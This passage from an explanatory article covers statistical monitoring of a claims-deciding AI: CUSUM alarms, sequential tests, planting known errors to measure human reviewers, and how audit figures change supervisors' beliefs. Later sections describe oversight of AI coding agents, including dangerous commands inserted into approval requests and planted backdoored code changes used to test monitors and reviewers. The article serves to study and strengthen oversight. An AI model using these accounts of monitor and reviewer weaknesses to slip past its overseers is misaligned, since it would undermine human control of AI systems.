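| 11 or more errors in a month | One in 2 years | 3.4 months | 1.5 months |
| 13 or more errors in a month | One in 10 years | 8.3 months | 2.4 months |
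| CUSUM score of 6 | One in 10 years | 5.4 months | 2.1 months |

The CUSUM detects a rise to 3% about three months sooner than the 13-error rule, with equally rare false alarms. This fits the view in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* that such charts detect small, gradual shifts better than methods that use only a recent window of data. The 11-error rule detects the rise even sooner than the CUSUM, but it produces five times as many false alarms.

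Hospitals use cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to monitor surgeons, and can update the score after every operation. The version in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* scores each outcome by how much more likely it is at the worse error rate than at the normal one. If the chart is set to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, a wrong decision adds ln(4%/2%), or 0.69, to the score, and a correct one adds ln(96%/98%), or −0.02, so one error cancels about 34 correct decisions. An insurer that audits claims throughout the month could use this version to raise an alarm before the month ends.

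### Looking as often as you like

A supervisor who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every week from all the audits so far, and acts as soon as it excludes 2%, has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year. If the AI's true error rate is still 2%, each calculation has about a 5% chance of excluding it, and there are 52 calculations in a year. These chances don't simply add up, because the calculations share data, but the overall chance of a false alarm still grows with each week.

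Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval for the error rate after each of 3,000 outputs. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, though they were wider.

The idea behind such intervals resembles a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 2%:

1. Start with a stake of $1.
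2. After each audited claim, multiply the stake by 2 (which is 4%/2%) if the AI was wrong, and by about 0.98 (which is 96%/98%) if it was right.
3. Sound the alarm if the stake ever reaches $20.

If the rate really is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whether the supervisor looks once a year or after every claim. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for controlling risk in AI agents, applies the general rule that waiting to raise the alarm until the evidence reaches 1/*δ* keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most *δ*.

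To get an interval, the supervisor makes a similar bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the stake is still below $20.

The stake in this bet can shrink without limit, so a good record delays detection of a later rise in the error rate. After a year of audits at 2%, the stake has typically shrunk to about a ten-billionth of a dollar. If the rate then rises to 4%, the stake takes about 11 months to reach $20, while a bet started on the day of the change would take one to two months. The insurer could start a new bet each January and accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. Or it could use the CUSUM, which never falls so far behind but will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

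*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human labeling needed by adding labels from an AI grader. At each step, the method estimates the average error rate since launch, using a few human labels to correct for the grader's mistakes. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of that average exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate by more than a chosen margin. The method's limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the grader is.

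In one test, a language model answered exam-style questions, and a monitoring method received one human label and 15 AI labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels. The AI labels shortened the delay by about 30 steps, but most of it remained because the average still included 200 steps of good answers. In a separate test on images, a method with no human labels never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed its limit.

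### Warnings that need no ground truth

Supervisors can spot some signs of drift with little effort. If the insurer's AI usually refuses 12% of claims and begins refusing 18%, something has changed. The refusals may all be correct, perhaps because fraud has increased, so the higher rate is a reason to audit more claims but can't replace the audit.

Luis and colleagues tried this kind of monitoring on two commercial AIs that read chest X-rays, using past images from two British hospital groups. At one group, CUSUM charts tracked how often each AI reported each abnormality, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers set the limits by simulation so that a stable AI would set off each alarm about 5% of the time. Most charts raised no alarm, but those for four abnormalities did. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, since the researchers ran many charts and did not correct for the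 number. The charts would also miss an AI that reported pneumonia as often as before but in the wrong patients.

Luis and colleagues also tracked how often staff accepted the AIs' readings. At one hospital group, the modelled acceptance rate rose from about 70% to a little over 80% across ten sessions. The researchers point out that they can't tell from the data whether staff learned to trust the AI appropriately or began to check it less.

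### After the alarm

An alarm means the audit result would be unlikely if the AI's error rate had not changed. Before acting on it, the insurer should audit a fresh random sample. Months that reach 11 errors by chance contain nearly 12 on average, about as many as a true error rate of 4% would produce. If the AI had not changed, a second sample of 300 would usually contain about six errors.

The measured error rate may change because the auditor has changed, not the AI. If a new adjuster takes over the audit and wrongly flags 2% of the AI's correct decisions, the measured rate will rise from 2% to about 4%. Having the previous adjuster rework some of the same claims would reveal this.

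If the rise is real, Feng and colleagues advise looking for the cause before choosing a correction, with help from the AI's developer and its users. Sorting the errors by type of claim is a good start. If the error rate hasn't risen for either windscreen or injury claims, the mix has probably shifted towards injury claims, which need more checking. If the errors cluster around one clause or began on one day, a changed policy or a software fault is more likely.

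### How much old evidence to keep after an update

When a supplier announces an update, the supervisor knows that the AI has changed but not whether its error rate has. The year of old audits may still be a good guide, or it may be worthless. The table compares four ways of using the old audits a month after the update, with 300 new audits in the first three rows. The second column shows how far the estimate typically is from the true error rate due to chance alone.

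| Use of the 3,600 old audits | Chance error if the rate stays at 2% | Average estimate if it rises to 4% | Average estimate if it falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 0.2 points | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Count each as a tenth of an audit | 0.4 points | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Discard them | 0.8 points | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Discard them and audit 1,200 new claims | 0.4 points | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Keeping old audits in the estimate can be costly even when the update reduces the AI's error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $10 check on every claim wastes $50,000 a month. A supervisor who averaged all the audits would need two years to bring the estimate down to the break-even rate of 1%.

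Discounting older results is a compromise that suits slow, unannounced drift. The supervisor could move the estimate a quarter of the way towards each month's result. After three months at 4%, the estimate would average about 3.2%, compared with 2.4% for the plain average. But for a known update, any fixed discount is a guess about how similar the two versions are. Ameur and colleagues guarantee their interval under repeated checks only if the agent does not change, so an update calls for a new interval.

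A full restart with heavier sampling is usually the best choice. The 900 extra audits cost $45,000 at $50 each, which is less than one month of needless checking in the example. The insurer can return to 300 audits a month once the estimate has settled. The extra audits may not be conclusive at first, since six errors in 1,200 claims would give an interval of 0.2% to 1.1%, which still just includes the break-even rate.

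The insurer can still use the old audits to test the new version before it goes live. It already knows the right answers to those 3,600 claims, so it can have the new version decide them and count the errors. This takes little work, but it doesn't account for any change in the claims themselves, and it will understate the error rate if the supplier trained the new version on those answers.

The alarm also needs a new baseline. If the update cuts the error rate to 1%, the auditor will find about three errors a month. A later return to 2% would double that to six, but a CUSUM that subtracts 8 from each month's count would usually stay at or near zero.

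## Planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch

If the insurer knew what share of the AI's errors its reviewer catches, it could use the 30 caught each month to make a second estimate of the AI's error rate, alongside the one from the audits. It could measure that share by slipping claims with known errors into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Planting errors also gives the insurer cases where it knows the right answer, which are scarce in real work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of professionals who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if someone already knew the right answer to each real case.

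### Combining planted and real errors

Planted errors measure the reviewer, not the AI. A reviewer who catches 15 of 100 planted errors has a catch rate of about 15%, whether the AI errs on 2% of claims or on 20%. To learn about the AI, the insurer has to combine this with the real errors the reviewer caught in the same month:

estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ (planted errors caught ÷ errors planted).

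Here that is 30 ÷ (15/100) = 200 errors, or 2% of 10,000 claims.

Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark 100 fish, put them back and see what share of the marked fish turn up in the next catch. If 15 do, they assume the net also caught 15% of the unmarked fish. Their count will be wrong if marked fish are easier to catch than unmarked ones, just as the insurer's estimate will be wrong if planted errors are easier to notice than real ones.

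Even with perfectly realistic planted errors, the estimate is rough. Catching 15 out of 100 is compatible with a catch rate from about 9% to 23%, which puts the number of real errors between roughly 130 and 320. Chance also affects how many real errors the reviewer catches, which widens the range to about 110 to 350. The wider range still rules out the 0.3% error rate the supervisor believed in. A random audit would have to rework nearly 600 claims to be as precise.

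Planting more errors narrows the range only up to a point. With 400 a month, it would still be about 130 to 300, because the estimate also depends on just 30 real catches. If rates held steady, a year of data, with 1,200 planted errors and 360 real catches, would narrow the range more, to about 170 to 235 real errors a month.

The count of real catches should include only confirmed errors. If a reviewer who catches 15% of planted errors objects to 50 real decisions, and 20 of those decisions turn out to be correct, only 30 are confirmed errors. Dividing 30 by 15% gives an estimate of 200 errors, while dividing all 50 objections by 15% would give 333.

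Regular planting can also reveal that the AI's error rate has doubled even if the reviewer's catch rate has halved, which would otherwise hide the increase. The reviewer would still find 30 real errors a month but only seven or eight of the 100 planted ones, so the estimate of real errors would rise to about 400 a month.

### Fictional weapons on airport screens

Airports have planted errors in this way for more than 20 years. Their method, threat image projection, adds pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images that security screeners examine. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

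1. The system picks a stored X-ray image of a threat from a library of about 1,000 and projects it at a random position onto the image of a real passenger's bag. It aims to do this for 2.9% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately shows whether it had projected a fictional threat.
4. If it had, the screener examines the same bag again without the projection, in case there is a real threat in it too. If it had not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.
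5. The system records each projected threat as a hit or a miss and calculates the screener's hit rate, which is the airport's name for a catch rate.

Airport screeners who don't react in time see a message that they missed a projected threat image, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005). At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low have to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

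Buser and colleagues checked whether these hit rates predict how well screeners detect real threats. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher hit rates on projected threats did better in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

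The projected images are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual fault or an unrealistic scene. In some images the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others a gun lay on top of a small purse, an unrealistic hiding place. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Among the bag images, they were less common when the threat was harder to see. The least realistic images therefore tend to be easy to detect, which could inflate that airport's average hit rate of 88%.

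### How many planted errors it takes to judge one person

Suppose two reviewers each see ten planted errors, and one catches three while the other catches none. The difference could easily be luck. In statistics, reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. It is 0 when the scores vary only by chance.

Using 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. They also found that reliability grows as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

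*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this formula, a screener would need to see about 170 projected threats for a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 400 for 0.9. With only ten, the reliability would be about 0.2.

The difficulty of planted errors matters as much as their number. Hofer and Schwaninger studied 333 screeners of cabin bags, nearly all of whom caught almost every projected threat. Even after months of data, the correlation between screeners' scores in different periods was at most 0.58. For 74 screeners of hold bags, who saw harder images, the correlation between scores from odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The insurer would likewise learn little about its reviewers from planted errors that everyone notices.

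A reviewer can also score high by raising the alarm too often, because one who objects to every claim catches every planted error. The cabin screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of the bags without a projected threat. The hold-bag system also planted harmless bags to measure each screener's false alarms.

The insurer can still estimate the AI's error rate, because that requires only the catch rate of the whole team. If ten reviewers each get ten planted errors, that is too few to rank them, but the team's catch rate is based on all 100. The insurer should plant more errors with reviewers who handle more claims, or the team's average will be misleading.

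### Why people miss rare errors

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage search (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also affects experienced radiologists and airport screeners.

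*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People can still tell targets from harmless items about as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one, and they may also stop searching sooner. A reviewer who has approved 49 correct claims in a row would therefore need a stronger reason to object to the fiftieth.

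The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research team, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. In the only attempt that increased the detection of rare targets, the researchers interrupted the ordinary work with a burst of images in which targets were common, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which fits the explanation that people had become more willing to report a target.

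In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, 50% did, and the screeners received feedback on every bag. Threats were rare again in the fifth. Screeners detected a larger share of threats when threats were common, and they did better in the fifth block than in the first three. That improvement is encouraging, but practice may have contributed to it, and the fourth block changed both the frequency of threats and the feedback.

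The same feedback can do harm when errors are rare. In a later experiment by Wolfe, 803 people labelled pictures of skin as cancer or a harmless mole. Getting feedback on one block of pictures made people more willing to report cancer in the next block if half the pictures had shown it, and less willing if only 20% had. An insurer that told its reviewers the outcome of all 300 audited claims would tell them 294 times that there was no error. That would correct their beliefs about the AI, but might also lead them to catch fewer errors.

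Planted errors may work as well scattered as grouped together. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The students received no feedback on the ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the ordinary ones by a similar amount whether the added displays came together or at random intervals, and false alarms stayed rare.

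In Becker and colleagues' next experiment, students had to find either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback itself.

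Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing insurance files, but the result suggests that the choice of planted errors matters. Suppose the insurer plants only wrongful refusals, and its reviewer learns to look for them and so catches more of them. The reviewer might then catch 30% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, many of which are wrongful payments. If there were 200 real errors, the reviewer would catch 40, and dividing 40 by 30% would give an estimate of only 133.

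Planting errors may not be the best use of money for an organisation that only wants to catch more errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each case. But double screening doesn't show how many cancers both people missed.

If planting errors does raise the catch rate, the benefit may justify a few extra false alarms. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate rises from 15% to 25%, which saves the insurer $20,000 a month, but the reviewer also wrongly objects to another 1% of correct decisions. Reworking those 98 claims would cost $4,900.

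### One dangerous request in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that planted one error for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers used the company's coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one of the agent's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

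Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous request. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the two rates come from different people. If careless testers clicked through requests faster, they may have been more likely to reach 50, which would explain part of the drop.

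Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve dangerous requests without noticing, but it is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate of programmers in general.

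In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic suggests that many users are approving by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse every dangerous request and users who refuse none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The 3% of requests that users refuse can't show how many are dangerous either, because people refuse requests for many other reasons. Dividing that 3% by 13.6% would give an absurd estimate that 22% of requests are dangerous.

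### Untested reviewers at AI companies

The leading AI companies also employ people to review what their own AI agents do, but much less is known about how many problems those reviewers catch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues observed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) that nobody had published a test of these reviewers comparable to the tests of automated monitors. Their organisation, Apollo Research, had tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into records of agents' work. OpenAI listed reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

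Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the work of a company's AI agents. The company would report the share of these flaws that got past both its monitors and its reviewers. They point out that American regulators already require clinical laboratories to take a similar test, in which they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

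The proposed figure would show how well the whole system works, but the company should also record where each flaw escaped. Suppose it plants 100 flaws. Monitors flag 90 of them, an automated filter passes 40 of those to people, and people recognise 30. Of the 70 flaws that escaped, the filter dropped 50 and people missed only ten, so fixing the filter would help much more than hiring more careful reviewers. The filter could easily cause most of the misses in practice, because Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read about 50.

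Because the reviewers have so few records to read, measuring how many flaws they themselves catch would take time. If the company added five planted flaws a week directly to their work, it would need 20 weeks to reach 100. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, to see how often the people in charge reject them. A company makes few such decisions, so the estimate would be rough. If its leaders rejected eight of ten flawed proposals, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

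### Finding realistic errors to plant

An invented error is probably easier to spot than a real one, because some real errors are ones nobody would think to invent. If so, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated number of real errors too low. The insurer can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors the AI has made, but how much this helps depends on how the insurer found those errors.

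Suppose 40 of the AI's 200 monthly errors are obvious and the other 160 are subtle. The reviewer catches 24 of the obvious ones (60%) and six of the subtle ones (just under 4%), for the usual total of 30. A random audit finds obvious and subtle errors in their true proportions, while the reviewer's past catches are mostly obvious errors.

| Source of the planted errors | Share that are obvious | Planted errors caught | Estimated real errors (true number: 200) |
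|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by random audits | 20% | 15% | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer caught before | 80% | 49% | 62 |
| Invented errors, all obvious | 100% | 60% | 50 |

The second source makes the AI's error rate look less than a third of what it is, but it is also the most tempting to use because the insurer already has a file of those errors.

The insurer can also use audits to check whether the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Its year of audits found 72 real errors, and it can look up how many of them the reviewer had caught. If the reviewer caught 11, the catch rate for real errors is probably between 9% and 25%. Catching half of the planted errors would then be strong evidence that the planted errors are too easy. This check can't replace planting, because it takes a year to collect as many real errors as the insurer can plant in a few weeks. Planted errors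 copied from audits also leave out the kinds of errors that auditors miss.

### When reviewers recognise the fakes

Reviewers may learn to tell which cases are planted, even if the errors in them are realistic. A planted claim might have an old date or a customer whose name has appeared before. The airport screeners saw an average of about 1,650 projected threats each over four years, enough for many images to become familiar. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but that may not have been enough to prevent this.

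Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they detect in real work. But if reviewers know only that some claims contain planted errors, they may check every claim more carefully, which would raise their catch rate for real errors too. The estimate would then stay accurate for as long as the planting continues. It fails when reviewers can tell which claims are planted and concentrate their effort on those.

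The insurer can test whether reviewers recognise planted errors. Whenever a reviewer objects to a claim, the insurer can ask them to guess whether the error was planted, then tell them the answer. Reviewers who guess much better than chance can tell which errors are planted. The insurer can also compare catch rates for new planted errors with those for errors it has used before.

### Keeping planted errors out of the AI's record and away from customers

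A reviewer who finds a planted error will blame the AI for it. Suppose the AI has improved and now errs on 0.5% of claims, or 50 a month, and a reviewer catches 90% of both real and planted errors. With 100 planted errors, the reviewer sees 45 real errors and 90 planted ones. If the reviewer attributes all 135 to the AI, they will estimate its error rate at about 1.3%, above the break-even rate of 1%.

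The insurer should therefore reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, whether or not they caught it, and count planted and real errors separately. Airport systems do both. But revealing planted errors may weaken their effect on attention. If Becker and colleagues are right, planted targets help people find real ones by making targets seem more common than they are, so a reviewer who keeps an accurate count of real errors may lose some of that benefit. This is less of a problem when a supervisor, rather than the reviewer, uses the separate counts to decide how much to check, because the reviewer can then search as though errors were common.

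The most serious practical danger is that a planted error reaches real use. At a catch rate of 15%, the reviewer approves 85 of the 100 planted errors every month. If the step that removes them misses one in 100, about ten planted errors a year will reach customers, some as wrongful refusals. At a software company, one planted flaw that ships could give attackers access to a product.

A test is safer if no planted error has to be removed afterwards. An airport's fictional bomb exists only on the screen. In Anthropic's test, the researchers changed only the words the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. The insurer could plant errors in copies of closed claims that are disconnected from its payment system, with new dates and names so that reviewers don't recognise them. If it changes the decision on a live claim instead, it has to show the reviewer the AI's original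 decision afterwards, just as a screener looks at the bag again without the fictional bomb. Otherwise, nobody will have reviewed the decision the customer receives.

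## Getting audit results into supervisors' beliefs and decisions

Audits and planted errors can give the insurer an accurate error rate, but the rate is useful only if it changes which claims people check. The supervisor has to receive the figure, believe it and act on it. Experiments suggest that people often don't complete all three steps. Most of these experiments were short and used AIs that erred far more often than the insurer's, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will.

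### Telling people how accurate an AI is

The simplest approach is to tell people how accurate the AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and repeated more detailed accuracy figures with every recommendation. They told the other half nothing about its accuracy.

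Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average and the uninformed group put it at 67.0%, a difference well within the range of chance. The informed group did learn something, since its individual estimates were about 14 points from the truth, compared with 18 in the uninformed group. But the two groups revised their answers in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, so most people would have done better by copying the AI. The true figure may have had little effect because the uninformed group's average estimate was only nine points too low. A supervisor who believes the error rate is 0.3% would be much more surprised to learn that it is 2%.

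The detailed figures may also have been the wrong kind for judging a recommendation. The researchers told people how often the AI was right about faces over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). Someone looking at a recommendation needs to know how often that recommendation is right, which was 73% for "over 21" and 80% for "under 21". Informed participants put these at 71% and 62%, so they underrated the "under 21" recommendation, which was the more reliable one. The figures didn't correct this mistake, though they probably didn't cause it, since the uninformed group made it too.

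An insurer can easily confuse its supervisors in this way. Suppose the AI refuses 1,200 of the month's 10,000 claims, 80 of those refusals are wrong, and the other 120 errors are wrongful payments. The AI has then refused 0.9% of valid claims, but 6.7% of its refusals are mistakes, and a reviewer checking a refusal needs the second figure.

Supervisors may also have heard another accuracy figure before they see the audit result, usually the supplier's. In the main experiment of *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online workers predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. The researchers told some of them that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data, and gave the rest no figure. People followed the model more when they had heard 90% or 95%, although it made the same predictions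 for everyone.

Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The accuracy claimed earlier had explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, but after this screen it explained only 1.4%. In a follow-up where the model got only 55% right, claiming 90% accuracy no longer had a detectably larger effect than claiming 60%. But in another follow-up, with 1,042 people, claiming 90% rather than 50% still increased reliance after people had seen the model do badly.

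So a measured result can largely displace a supplier's claim, though the claim may still have some influence. The insurer's supplier could honestly quote an error rate of just under 0.9%, which is below break-even. Once the insurer has its own audit results, it should remove the supplier's figure from the material its supervisors use, because supervisors who see both figures might settle on something in between.

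### Showing people one outcome at a time

An insurer could instead tell the supervisor whether the AI was right on each audited claim. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted whether couples would want a second date and could revise their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some saw charts explaining what had influenced the AI, and some learned the real outcome after each case. Learning the outcomes moved people's predictions noticeably closer to the AI's in both experiments. The explanations had a smaller effect that wasn't reliable. Neither made people's final predictions much more accurate.

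Greater reliance was sensible there because the AI was better than most participants, but relying more on an AI doesn't show that someone knows how often it is wrong. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked for that belief directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with one simulated AI on ten grammar questions (where it was right 30% of the time), ten travel plans (60%) and ten questions about pictures (90%). After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely they thought it was to be right next time.

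The researchers compared each change in belief with a standard benchmark:

expected accuracy = (*S* × starting belief + correct answers seen) ÷ (*S* + all answers seen),

where *S* is the number of past cases the starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten cases. One wrong answer should bring them down to 7/11, or about 64%. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, which in this example would leave them at 67%.

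That average turned out to hide two very different patterns. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the same 7,200 answers, they found that 67.3% of stated beliefs hadn't changed at all after feedback. Among those that had changed, the typical movement was about 95% of the benchmark. (This second figure describes only the cases where people moved, so it doesn't show that they were nearly perfect learners.)

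Participants who never changed an answer in all 30 trials seem to have failed to learn how accurate the AI was. They started about 30 percentage points away from its true accuracy, like everyone else, and were still 30 points away at the end of each task, while the others had closed the gap to 21. Their beliefs may have shifted slightly even though their answers didn't, because people round their answers and may not bother to move a slider by two points.

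Stated beliefs changed more often when the outcome was surprising. This is a problem for anyone supervising a fairly reliable AI, because its correct answers are no surprise. If the insurer reported its audited claims one by one, nearly every report would confirm what the supervisor already thought. A summary such as "Six errors in 300, and you expected one" gives the same information in a form that is hard to overlook. Biswas and colleagues suggest trying cumulative summaries but haven't tested them.

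Showing supervisors individual outcomes works much better when the AI makes many errors. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and learned the answer immediately after each trial. Those with an overconfident AI judged correctly in 55% of their first ten trials and 87% of their last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who were told the right answers also learned to resist an assistant that was always wrong.

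But the AI in that confidence experiment was wrong half the time, so 50 trials contained about 25 errors. The insurer would have to audit 1,250 random claims to show its supervisor 25 errors, which would take more than four months at 300 claims a month. Some patterns are also hard to learn even with constant feedback. In the group whose AI was wrong more often when it sounded more confident, 44% of people failed to learn this, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. If an audit finds that the AI's most confident decisions are its least accurate, the insurer should tell supervisors directly.

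### Why people who correct errors may misjudge the trend

Reviewers also get feedback from correcting the AI themselves. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found in 2020 that people who corrected a system's mistakes underrated its accuracy, whether the system was getting better or worse. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) follows up that finding. The researchers' explanation is that people remember errors they have spent time fixing.

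Their three newer experiments only partly support this. In one, 107 people checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong, and some people also redrew the boxes. Those who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the two groups did not clearly differ in trust. Across all participants, accuracy estimates fell between the first round and the last, although the system's accuracy had stayed the same.

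The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was also right 80% of the time throughout, but this time people thought it was improving. Correcting the system made no detectable difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that a misplaced box feels like a plain failure, while choosing the most relevant words in a passage feels more like teaching the system because the choice is partly a matter of opinion. This is a guess, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

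The useful result for the insurer is that people thought one system was getting worse and another was improving when both were steady. They had been told not to count errors as they worked, and a busy reviewer wouldn't count them either. A reviewer's feeling that the AI "has been getting worse lately" could be a reason to check the audit counts, but it can't replace them.

### From belief to checking

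A changed belief usually affects what people do. In the experiment with three tasks, people were more likely to hand a question to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves. But beliefs also spread from one kind of work to another. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy in grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. A supervisor who sees the AI handle thousands of windscreen claims well may give it too much credit on injury claims. A poor start on one type of claim could instead keep expectations of the others too low.

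People can rely on an AI selectively if they know how well they would do without it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told participants that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and let them find out their own accuracy. In one task, judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, people working alone got about 95% of the easy displays right and about 52% of the hard ones. Participants given the algorithm learned to ignore it on the easy displays and use it on the hard ones, which was the best strategy.

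The insurer can't assume that a supervisor who accepts the audited error rate will change the checking to match. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others in which people had to identify honours students from their grades. They received a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some were also warned that most people who try to beat it do worse. Most tried anyway and scored lower than the rule would have. They departed from the rule even more when they received feedback.

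### A monthly report for the claims office

Suppose the supplier last updated the insurer's AI six months ago. Since then, an auditor has reworked 150 windscreen claims and 150 injury claims each month, but the supervisor has heard only the overall error rate, which is about 2%. This is above the break-even rate of 1%, so the supervisor sends every claim for a $10 check, which costs $100,000 a month. The insurer now replaces the single figure with a one-page report. Before opening it, the supervisor writes down how many errors they expect the latest audit to have found in each type of claim. Knowing only the overall rate, they predict three in each sample.

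| | Windscreen claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided this month | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Supervisor's prediction | 3 errors in 150 | 3 errors in 150 |
| Errors found this month | 1 in 150 | 13 in 150 |
| Errors found in each month since the update | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 11, 14, 10, 12, 11, 13 |
| Total since the update | 4 in 900 | 71 in 900 |
| Error rate, with 95% interval | 0.4% (0.2% to 1.1%) | 7.9% (6.3% to 9.8%) |
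| Break-even rate | 1% | 1% |

Because the supervisor wrote down a prediction, they have to explain why they expected three errors among the injury claims when the audit found 13. If the AI really erred on 2% of injury claims, fewer than one audit in 10,000 would find 13 or more errors.

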